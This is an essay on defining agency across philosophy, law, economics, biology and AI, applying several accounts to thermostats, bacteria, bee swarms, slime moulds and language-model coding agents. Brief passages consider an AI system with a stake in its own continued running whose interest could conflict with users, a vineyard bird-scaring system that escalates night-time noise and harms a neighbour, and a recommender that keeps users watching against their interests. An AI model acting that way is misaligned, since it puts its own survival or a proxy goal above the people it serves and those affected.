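# Defining agency for AI systems that cooperate and compete with humans and other organisms

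## What does it mean to call something an agent?

An agent, in the sense common to philosophy, biology, economics and computer science, is a system that acts to achieve a goal, and agency is the capacity to act in this way. A woman who walks to a shop to buy bread is an agent on every account, but researchers disagree about bacteria, insect colonies and companies, and now about AI systems that book travel, answer customers and write software with little supervision. Some of the disagreement concerns facts, such as what goes on inside a neural network. Much of it arises because the word "agent" has several established meanings, so two people can give opposite answers about the same machine and both be right.

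The widest meaning of "agent", anything that changes something else, is too broad to help much. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) points out that chemists call any substance that takes part in a reaction an agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere". The encyclopedia's *Action* opens by contrasting fire, which acts on the log it burns, with ants, which act in some further sense when they build a nest. Four narrower uses cause most of the confusion: the doer of an intentional action, the representative who acts for someone else, the decision-maker in a mathematical model, and the software that companies sell as an "AI agent".

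### Acting for a reason

Much of the philosophy of agency since the 1950s starts from intentional action. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when the person asking wants a reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water to a house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally. If he replied to one of the questions that he had not been aware of doing that, his action would not be intentional under that description, even though his arms would move in the same way.

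Donald Davidson added in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. A reason, on his account, is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but only the haircut pair explains it, and Davidson argued that this can only be because that pair caused Larry to go.

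The standard theory of intentional action developed from this. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and, in most later versions, intentions make sense of it from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. A being is an agent if its inner organisation lets such mental states cause such movements. Agents also do things they do not intend. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, lights a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Ferrero explains that, on Davidson's view, this person performs a single action, a movement of the finger, which can be described in several ways and is intentional under only some of those descriptions.

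Most of the theory's problems come from the phrase "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. A fitting desire and belief have caused the fitting movement, yet he did not let go intentionally. One family of repairs requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, and the climber's was not, since his hands would have slipped in the same way if the rope had been stickier. Harry Frankfurt required that the agent guide the movement while it is under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. But both repairs shift attention from what precedes a movement to how it adjusts as it goes on, and many things without beliefs adjust their movements. Another entry in the encyclopedia classes Frankfurt's example of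 a spider as goal-directed activity, a level between involuntary behaviour and intentional action.

The standard theory is very restrictive if it is meant to cover all agency. Davidson held in 1982 that only human beings have the attitudes it requires, because he thought that having them takes language. He considered language necessary but not sufficient, so a fluent chatbot would not automatically qualify. On a milder reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds that involve no inner representation of a goal. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) go much further in *Agents and Their Actions*, where they hold that some agents are inanimate and that some human actions are not intentional under any description. The milder reading is the useful one here, because including human psychology in the definition would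 settle whether animals and machines are agents before anyone had examined them.

### Acting for someone else

Lawyers use "agent" for one side of a relationship. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a short definition from a US federal appeals court, likewise describes an agent as a person who performs services for another person. The principal sets the goal, and the agent uses discretion in pursuing it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose employer says at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how to send it. The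 assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would charge $100 and the postal service $75. The legal test is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the instruction allowed the most expensive option, and Desai and Riedl think it probably did.

An organisation can be an agent in this sense, but Kleinberger (2011) writes in a law textbook that a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. When the customer brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a legal agent would help companies avoid responsibility in this way, and they propose to use agency law only as a list of harms that engineers should prevent.

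### Choosing in a model

Economists and computer scientists use "agent" to name a role in a model. In reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error with numerical rewards, the agent is whatever learns and chooses, and everything outside it is the environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the textbook that Desai and Riedl use for the computer-science view, define a rational agent as one that selects, for every possible sequence of observations, the action with the best expected score on a performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. The modeller decides where to draw the line between agent and environment, and the programmer supplies the performance measure. These definitions don't require an agent to have desires, a body or legal personality.

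The vocabulary of these models recurs in most formal work on agency, and a commuter with an umbrella is enough to explain it. Her *goal* is to arrive dry. Her possible *actions* are to take the umbrella or to leave it. A *policy* is the rule, fixed or learned, by which a system chooses actions from what it has observed, for instance "take the umbrella if the forecast puts the chance of rain above 20 per cent". A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers: say 10 for arriving dry with free hands, 8 for arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for arriving wet. The expected utility of an action $a$ weights each outcome $o$ by its probability:

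$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

If the chance of rain is $p$, taking the umbrella yields a utility of 8 whether or not it rains, and leaving it yields an expected utility of $10(1-p)$. Taking it is better whenever $p$ is above 0.2, so the 20 per cent rule is the best policy for this utility function. A commuter who follows the same rule out of habit will behave identically until something changes, so her behaviour alone does not show whether she is maximising utility or following a habit.

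A *causal model* is a set of variables with a statement of how each depends on the others. Here the state of the atmosphere affects both the forecast and the rain, the forecast determines whether the commuter takes her umbrella, and the rain and the umbrella together determine whether she gets wet. An *intervention* sets a variable or a mechanism from outside to see what else changes. If someone changes the forecast on her phone to "dry", she will leave the umbrella at home, but the change will not affect whether it rains. The forecast and the rain are correlated in any weather record, so showing that neither causes the other requires an intervention, or a model that predicts the result of one.

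### Software for sale

Bent traces the use of "agent" in artificial intelligence to a 1973 paper on the "actor" model of computation, and quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned in 1995 that the word might become a "noise term". Product definitions have since multiplied. Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that the model decide the control flow of an application. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly perceives, reasons, acts and observes the result until it reaches a goal or exhausts a budget. These products mostly have in common a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, and the plain name for that is "language-model agent".

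The definitions classify real products differently. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give GitHub Copilot as an example of an agentic system because it monitors a programmer's work and generates or modifies code in response. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) requires a system to receive a goal rather than a task specification, select its own tools, track its state across steps, and deliver finished work without human intervention along the way. Copilot does not meet the last condition when it offers suggestions for a programmer to accept one by one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products, including chat assistants with tools, browser agents and enterprise agents, and warns that such terms can make the systems sound misleadingly human. A company's choice to sell a product as an agent is evidence about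 the product's design and marketing, but it does not establish whether the product has a goal.

### Five test cases

Five systems serve to compare the definitions.

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it is warm enough. It senses the temperature, and its actions keep the room near a target. Any definition of an agent that requires only these features includes thermostats. Desai and Riedl cite a 2011 legal study that lists smart thermostats among artificial agents, while Bent requires multi-step planning, which would exclude an ordinary thermostat. It is also unclear whether the 20-degree goal belongs to the thermostat or to the householder who set it.

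The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs and tumbles between them, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when nutrient concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. Its control rule is hardly more complex than a thermostat's, but nobody set it, and a bacterium that fails to find food dies. Biologists who treat self-maintenance as the defining feature of agency count the bacterium as an agent but not the thermostat.

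When a honeybee colony splits, a swarm has to find a new home. Scouts inspect cavities and advertise them to other bees by dancing, longer for better sites. Once enough scouts gather at one site, the swarm flies there. Few scouts see more than one site, so the comparison takes place in the swarm, and the swarm rather than any individual bee may be what chooses.

A language-model coding agent receives an instruction such as "fix the login bug". It reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. Unlike a bacterium, it can state its goal in English, but it has learned from human writing about goals, so the statement is weak evidence that it has the goal. The agent might be the trained model, one running copy of it, or the whole program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools.

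The last case is a person working with that coding agent. She asks for a feature, rejects the first attempt, borrows an idea from the second and changes her mind about what she wanted. The finished program may not match any plan she had at the start. There may be two agents, one agent with a tool, or a single agent made up of both.

### What a definition has to do

A useful definition of agency must at least exclude things like rocks. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef, with a grain of sand adrift in the current. The two may trace similar paths, but only the larva's is best explained by its use of outside information and its own resources to accomplish a task. Other cases fall awkwardly in between, such as a motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to stimuli in a fixed way. Chai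 and Railton grant it only the barest form of agency.

Mathematics alone cannot exclude a rock from the definition of an agent, because a rock perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to staying put and 0 to everything else. The definition needs a further condition that excludes rocks. This condition must not mention neurons, speech or any other feature of familiar animals, or it will exclude unfamiliar bodies without justification. It must also apply to parts and to groups. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. This matters for honeybee swarms, for example.

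Finally, the definition must be checkable, meaning that two observers with the same evidence should be able to reach the same verdict, or at least say which further observation would settle it. This requirement is hard to meet under the standard theory, since nobody knows how to check a bacterium or a language model for beliefs in a way that all sides would accept. Vagueness already causes practical problems. Bent finds that competing tests of AI agents each measure what their creators assumed an agent was. Wissuchek and Zschech require their own classification to fit common sense and have a place for every AI system, including those with no agency. A classification can meet both conditions and still leave open whether agency is all-or-nothing, a matter of degree, or a profile along several dimensions.

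### A vineyard, a program and a flock of starlings

Suppose a grower connects an AI system to cameras and loudspeakers in her vineyard and tells it to keep starlings off the grapes. The system chooses which sounds to play and when. After ten days the birds ignore most of the sounds. The system then plays them louder and through the night, and the flock moves to a neighbour's cherry orchard and strips it.

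Someone who models the starlings as a passive hazard that noise keeps out will predict that more noise means less damage, and will overlook the risk to the nearby cherries. Someone who models them as agents in search of safe food will expect them to learn which sounds are harmless and, once driven off, to try the nearest other fruit. Predictions about the software also depend on whether it has a goal. Switching off one loudspeaker won't affect the others if the software is just a timer, but if its goal is to keep the camera image empty, it will probably use the others to compensate. And if the grower and her system together form one agent whose goal is to save the grapes, she will put out nets when the system is unplugged.

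Treating something as an agent to predict its behaviour does not make it liable for what it does. The starlings ate the cherries, and a good forecast treats them as agents, but no court will hold them liable. If the software is only an instrument, the grower answers for it as she would for a tractor. If the law treated it as her representative, the dispute would depend on what authority it had, and on whether "keep the starlings off" could reasonably cover noise at three in the morning. In either case, she could be liable for damage to the orchard that she didn't intend, because recklessness, negligence and strict liability all cover unintended effects, as Hornsby (1998) observes in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*. She is also not the only candidate for blame. *AI Agents are not ready* lists four parties or components that steer such a system at once: the user who gives the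 instruction, the provider that trains and hosts the model, the platform around it, and the tools it calls. The neighbour's lawyer would want to know which of these led the system to use noise instead of nets.

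## Do organisms have a kind of agency that machines lack?

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think that organisms are real agents and that machines merely behave like them. In their view, an organism has goals of its own because it must keep working to stay alive, while a machine has only the goals that people give it. For example, a starling that finds no food starves, but software that fails to keep starlings off a vineyard's grapes keeps running, even though the grower loses money.

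In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned this idea into a definition that researchers have since applied to both chatbots and cells. They noticed that earlier definitions from robotics and AI explained agency with words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are no clearer than "agent". Those definitions all described a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They drew three conditions from this description, and their definition requires an agent to meet all three.

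### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

The first condition, *individuality*, requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't all owe their boundaries to observers, since an observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. But this regress shows only that at least one agent must define its own boundary. That agent could be a person, who could then draw boundaries around machines. Their answer, taken from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that an artefact's identity comes only from the people who recognise it.

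The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*: the system must be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. It is surprisingly hard to say what "source" means here. It can't mean the supplier of the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and is still acting. Statistical influence doesn't settle it either, since a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off one follow almost the same path down. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on control over the terms of the interaction:

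$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)\ \text{ with } p\in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third adds that, for some period $T$, the agent changes one of those conditions, $p$. For example, a diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and from then on gravity causes most of her motion. The formula's inventors concede that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

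*Normativity*, the third condition, requires that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start within her, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any goal of hers. A system can also benefit by its own standard without acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the result is good by the kitten's standard, but the cat is the one acting.

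In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, helps keep at least one other going, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network must also adjust its interactions with its environment in ways that help maintain the network.

### The bacterium, the thermostat and the coding agent

*E. coli* meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. This cycle makes the cell an individual. It also makes sugar good for the cell and poison bad for it, independently of any observer. When the cell changes how its flagella rotate and drifts towards sugar, it regulates its interaction with its surroundings according to what is good or bad for it. Water that passes through the membrane by osmosis may also benefit the cell, but the cell isn't acting,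 because it doesn't regulate the flow. Under this definition, the same bacterium can therefore be an agent in one kind of interaction and not in another.

A thermostat regulates something, since it switches the heating on and off. But a factory made its parts, and they would last just as long if the switch never moved. The householder sets its standard, the target temperature. If she turns the dial from 20 degrees down to 5, the room will get colder, but the thermostat will be no worse off.

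Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. They find no individuality, because people build, run and repair the system. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. They find no normativity either, because training adjusts the network to reduce a "loss", a measure of error that engineers chose. They find that language models partly meet the asymmetry condition. A bare model runs only when prompted, but it feeds its own output back into itself, and developers can add memory, planning, self-checking and tools that let it change its own course.

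Barandiaran and Almendros accept that human purposes shape language models. They call a language model "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote with purposes in mind, and "purpose-bound" because later training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. Coding agents have weakened one of their arguments, though. They write that a language model never realises its mistakes unless somebody prompts it, and they take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own. But a coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another fix has detected its failure without further prompting from the user. They can still reply that the standard came from the user's instruction and that a failed test threatens nothing in the agent.

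Companies often describe AI products as "autonomous", but not in the biological sense. In *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024) report a computer science definition of a strongly autonomous agent as one that controls its own state, reacts to events, persists, pursues goals and takes initiative. A coding agent can meet most of these criteria. The same article quotes the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who hold that a system that has a metabolism and acts on its environment is autonomous and "therefore a biological organism". Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo contrast the many approaches that treat the autonomy of living things and artificial agents as differing at most in degree with the biological tradition, which sees a difference in kind.

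### How staying alive could set a standard

The biological account depends on a link between how an organism is built and what it does. According to Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), self-construction and action are two aspects of one organisation in the simplest organisms. A cell swims using the same kinds of chemical and energetic processes that maintain it. Larger organisms that depend on movement developed a specialised system for sensing and moving, which Moreno and Etxeberria describe as decoupled from metabolism in its operation but still dependent on it for its construction. This decoupling allows animals to pursue things that have little to do with their immediate need for food.

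A marble in a bowl settles into equilibrium and stays there without effort, but a bacterium at equilibrium is dead. Barandiaran (2025) builds on this contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which traces agency from the first self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy and holds that in agents, goals take the place of equilibria. A cell's processes have to run in a certain way or the cell will soon cease to exist, and this "have to" is supposed to be the simplest kind of norm.

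A sceptic may object that the biologist has only described what will happen and added the word "ought". A candle flame also melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if the wax runs out, yet few people would say that it has a goal. The definition can exclude the flame because the flame doesn't adjust how it interacts with the wax and air to keep itself alight. But then self-maintenance isn't enough to produce a norm, and the definition depends heavily on regulation, which thermostats and coding agents also perform to some degree. The bacterium is still special because it has both, and its regulation serves its self-maintenance.

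None of this limits agency to life as we know it. Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent that exists from the simplest that could exist, in a laboratory or at the origin of life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In their account, the processes in the network can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. A person's habits can sustain one another, which would explain how someone can fail as a violinist while staying healthy.

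### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) give part of this account a mathematical form in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They propose that information is meaningful to a system when the system needs it to continue existing. To test this, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system lasts as well as before.

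To do this they need a measure of how far a system still exists after a time $\tau$, which they call its viability. Their usual choice is negative entropy:

$$V(p_{X_\tau})=\sum_{x} p(x_\tau)\log p(x_\tau)$$

Entropy is high when a system might be in any of a great many states. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make up a living bacterium, so if the arrangement could be almost anything, the bacterium is almost certainly dead. The value of the information is the difference between viability in the normal case and viability after scrambling, where $\hat{p}$ marks the scrambled case:

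$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau})-V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau})$$

Rocks moved from one field to another crumble no faster over the next year, so their correlations with the old field did almost nothing to help them persist. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean is in much the same state an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter, and remember where, are more likely to die if someone moves them to another forest. Correlations with the environment can also be harmful. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better if its information about the food were scrambled.

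The method also separates useful information from useless. In one of their models, food lies with equal probability in one of five places, and a forager starts out knowing which. That knowledge amounts to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. The forager can reach any of the three middle places at once, so it loses nothing if it can't tell them apart. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach:

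$$2\times 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

About 60 per cent of the forager's information is therefore meaningful to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of such information. This definition makes agency a matter of degree and excludes rocks without referring to cells or brains.

If a thermostat received its readings from a house in another city, the room would get too cold or too hot, but the thermostat would last just as long. If a coding agent received the files of the wrong project, it would leave the login bug unfixed, but the model would continue to exist. Over a longer period the result is less clear. A provider may withdraw a model that keeps failing at its work, so the model's information could affect how long people use it. But the withdrawn model can sit unchanged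 on a disk for years, and by the entropy measure it would still exist. The model's information would contribute much to its viability only if the researcher defined viability as the number of copies running.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the researcher chooses the viability function, just as an economist chooses a utility function. They defend the choice partly by arguing that a system has to survive to pursue almost any goal over time. But this also holds for goals that someone else has assigned. A coding agent has to keep running to fix the login bug, so evidence that it acts to keep running wouldn't show that survival was its own goal.

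### Are an AI system's goals borrowed?

According to one argument, machines have only borrowed goals. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* calls an organism's goal of keeping itself alive "intrinsic" because it originates within the organism. An AI system gets its goals from a training objective and from its users' instructions. It doesn't produce or repair itself, so its existence doesn't depend on what it achieves. On this view, its successes and failures are good or bad for people, not for the system itself.

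Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a prominent case in 2022 that organisms have a kind of agency that machines lack. Drawing on their work, Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that video recommendation systems don't maintain the physical conditions for their own existence and can't actively expand the types of action open to them, as organisms do through exploration and evolution. Jaeger and other co-authors have since argued that an organism has to work out what is relevant to it in a world that doesn't come as a list of options, whereas an algorithm starts from a problem somebody has already framed. Coding agents are a partial counterexample to the point about new actions, since they can write a tool they lacked and then use it, although people still decide what the tool is allowed to access.

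This argument mixes two different complaints, that the system's goals came from outside it and that it has nothing at stake.

The complaint about origin is the weaker of the two. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), treats organisms as agent-like because their evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal. Natural selection built that goal into bacteria, so if an outside origin were enough to make a goal borrowed, theirs would be borrowed too. Engineers have intentions and natural selection doesn't, but this difference doesn't help the complaint much. Shepherds bred collies on purpose to herd sheep, and the wish to herd still belongs to the collie. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are especially poorly placed to object to a goal's origin, because they want a theory that ignores a system's history. On one historical view, a black spot means "fly" to a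 frog because snapping at such spots helped its ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject that view partly because it is hard to apply to protocells and synthetic organisms.

Evolved goals are also a problem for the idea that an organism's norms all come from maintaining itself. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but evolution can favor stinging because it protects the bee's relatives. A defender of the biological account can say that the norm here belongs to the colony, but must then admit that the bee does something purposeful by a standard other than its own survival.

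Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind who wrote on the subject in the 1980s and 1990s, used learning to separate agents from other systems. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The strip controls the heating only because an engineer wired it up that way. Suppose a bird eats a striped butterfly, falls ill, and then avoids striped butterflies. Something in the bird that registers stripes now controls its behaviour because of what stripes meant in the bird's own past. By this test, a bacterium with an inborn response to sugar ranks below the bird, and a trained network could rank above the bacterium, which reverses the order given by the biological account.

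The best reply is that being ill was bad for the bird before it had learned anything, whereas nothing was bad for the network until engineers chose a loss function. Dretske's account explains how an inner state comes to control behaviour, but learning from success and failure requires a standard of success, which the bird's body supplies.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people take on norms from their society, and require only that the individual internalises the norm, acts on it, and is in some way affected by success or failure. A model being trained by reinforcement learning seems to meet this description, because its own successful and failed attempts change the network. Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a language model is not even directly affected by its own activity fits a finished model with fixed weights better than a model in training. Still, the changes made in training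 don't keep the network in existence. The training program would just as readily reshape the network towards the opposite goal, and it doesn't depend on the network in return. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

A machine could, however, have something at stake. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is only a small step towards this, since a flat battery leaves its parts intact and anyone can recharge it. Suppose that a coding agent had to earn the money for its own servers, and that running out of money would permanently stop all its copies and erase its files. Scrambling its information about its customers would then shorten its existence, so it would pass Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test. It would also come closer to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because its earnings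 would pay for the computing that produced them, although people would still make and repair the hardware. The biological account doesn't rule out such a system. If the account is right, present AI systems lack this kind of agency because of how people build and run them, and a developer who gave a system this agency would also give it an interest that could conflict with its users' interests.

Systems without such an interest can also conflict with their users. Crook's example is a recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching. It has no body to look after and does nothing until somebody opens the app, but it can keep a user watching when she would, on reflection, rather be asleep. To predict what it will recommend, one needs to know what it optimises and how well. Whether the goal is borrowed makes little difference to that prediction, but it matters more to whether anything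 can go well or badly for the system itself.

### The five test cases under this definition

| System | Does it make and maintain itself? | Does it regulate its interaction? | Does its own upkeep set the norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, in one respect | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Coding agent | No | Partly | No | No |
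| Person with coding agent | Only the person does | Yes | Only for the person | The person is, the pair is not |

Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work, but a honeybee colony fits their definition well. Foragers bring in food, nurse bees feed it to larvae, and the larvae grow into new nurses and foragers. A worker cut off from the colony soon dies. A swarm that picks a draughty cavity may not survive the winter, so its choice can fail by the standard of the colony's own survival. Each bee also counts as an agent, since the definition allows one agent to contain others.

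The person and her coding agent don't depend on each other in this way. The work stops if she walks away, but she goes on living if the software crashes. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what status tools have, and some devices are more plausibly part of the agent who uses them than a coding agent is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin to match. If its readings are scrambled, the patient may die.

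## Is a system an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does?

The biological account classifies a system by how it maintains itself. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test: whether the best way to predict a system is to work out what it ought to believe and want, and then expect it to do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and wants. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. In his view, anything the method predicts well really does have beliefs and goals, regardless of what it is made of or where its goals came from, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

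Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what something, such as a chess computer, will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* calculates the computer's next move from its circuits and voltages. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation during a game. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes the program does what its programmer intended, so she can ignore the circuits unless something breaks. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* needs to know only the rules of chess and that the computer is trying to win. If she attacks its queen, she expects it to save the queen. Her prediction takes seconds, but it will fail if the computer plays badly.

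Dennett argued that the intentional stance is more than a shortcut for people who can't do the physics, because it captures something that physics alone would miss. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from the positions of its particles. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he places the order. But they might not notice that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett held that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. He accepted that the same behaviour can contain several such patterns, with some descriptions shorter and others more accurate, and that there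 need not be any further fact about which is right.

### One slime mould, four models

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. When there is food at two points in a maze, it first spreads through every passage, then withdraws from the dead ends and the longer routes until a tube along the shortest path connects the food. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how researchers in different fields would model this behaviour.

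A control theorist would treat the slime mould as a network of feedback loops. If $\rho_i$ is the amount of protoplasm in tube $i$, $\rho_i^*$ is a target level that depends on nutrients, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring tubes, then

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^*-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_{j\in N(i)}(\rho_j-\rho_i)$$

Each tube moves towards its target at a rate set by $\alpha$ and exchanges material with its neighbours at a rate set by $\beta$. The equation stores no record of earlier mazes, so the model predicts that the slime mould won't improve with practice.

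A developmental biologist would treat each region of the cell as a competent part with local goals, and the goal of the whole as a function of those goals and how the regions coordinate. She would expect the slime mould to cope with new disturbances. Hallgren doesn't specify this function, so the model gives no numerical predictions. A cognitive scientist would probably not call the slime mould an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of the maze. She would predict that it learns nothing from one maze that helps it in the next. A computer scientist would describe the slime mould as a parallel search algorithm, and would predict how the solution time grows with the size of the maze.

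Hallgren concludes that scientists choose among these models for their predictive value, and that this choice doesn't reveal an inherent property of the slime mould. This is persuasive for part of the disagreement. The control theorist grants the slime mould a minimal kind of agency and the cognitive scientist grants it none, but both predict that it won't learn, so they disagree only about how to use the word "agency".

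But other parts of the disagreement are factual. Hallgren's comparison contains no data, but Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour published a relevant experiment in 2016. They made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine to reach food. The slime moulds hesitated at first. Over several days, they began to cross as readily as they would a clean bridge. A model without memory can't explain this, whichever field it comes from.

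### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a system described by a rule that links what it senses to what it does. An "agent" is a system described by a goal, from which the observer works out what it will do. The same object can be described in both ways, so they calculate which kind of description predicts its behaviour better:

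$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is what the system sensed and $y$ is what it did. $M_g$ is the probability that a goal-seeking system would have done $y$, averaged over the goals the observer considers, with more weight on those she initially thought more likely. $M_d$ is the same average over mechanical rules. The formula assumes that the observer initially thought the two kinds of description equally likely.

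Suppose that a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right. An observer considers two hypotheses equally likely. One is that the robot is an agent with the goal of taking the shortest route to the charger, and the other is that it follows a mechanical rule and always moves right. Each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the move it favours and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. The charger is eight squares to the right, and the robot moves right eight times. Both hypotheses give this path a probability of $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, so the probability that the robot is an agent stays at 0.5, however many of these straight runs the observer watches.

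Now suppose the charger is only two squares to the right, but there is a wall in between. The wall extends down to the edge of the grid and rises two squares above the robot's row. The robot goes up three squares, right two and down three. Each of these steps is the best one available, so the goal hypothesis again gives the path a probability of about 0.43. "Always moves right" predicts only two of the eight steps:

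$$0.9^2\times\left(\frac{0.1}{3}\right)^6\approx 1.1\times 10^{-9}$$

The probability that the robot is an agent is now about 0.999999997.

The observer is this certain only because they considered just one mechanical rule. A robot that keeps the wall on its right-hand side would take the same eight steps. If the observer adds this rule and divides the weight for mechanical rules equally between the two, $M_d$ rises to about 0.215, and the probability that the robot is an agent falls to 0.67. The quickest way to separate the remaining hypotheses is to intervene by moving the charger and seeing whether the robot's path changes.

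Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with four coloured balloons. The mechanical rules for a device could respond only to the square in front of the system and its last move, which still allowed about $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent's only possible goals were the four balloons. When the system moved in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. They also favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain in any other way. When the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the odds favoured an agent only if the agent description allowed for changes of goal.

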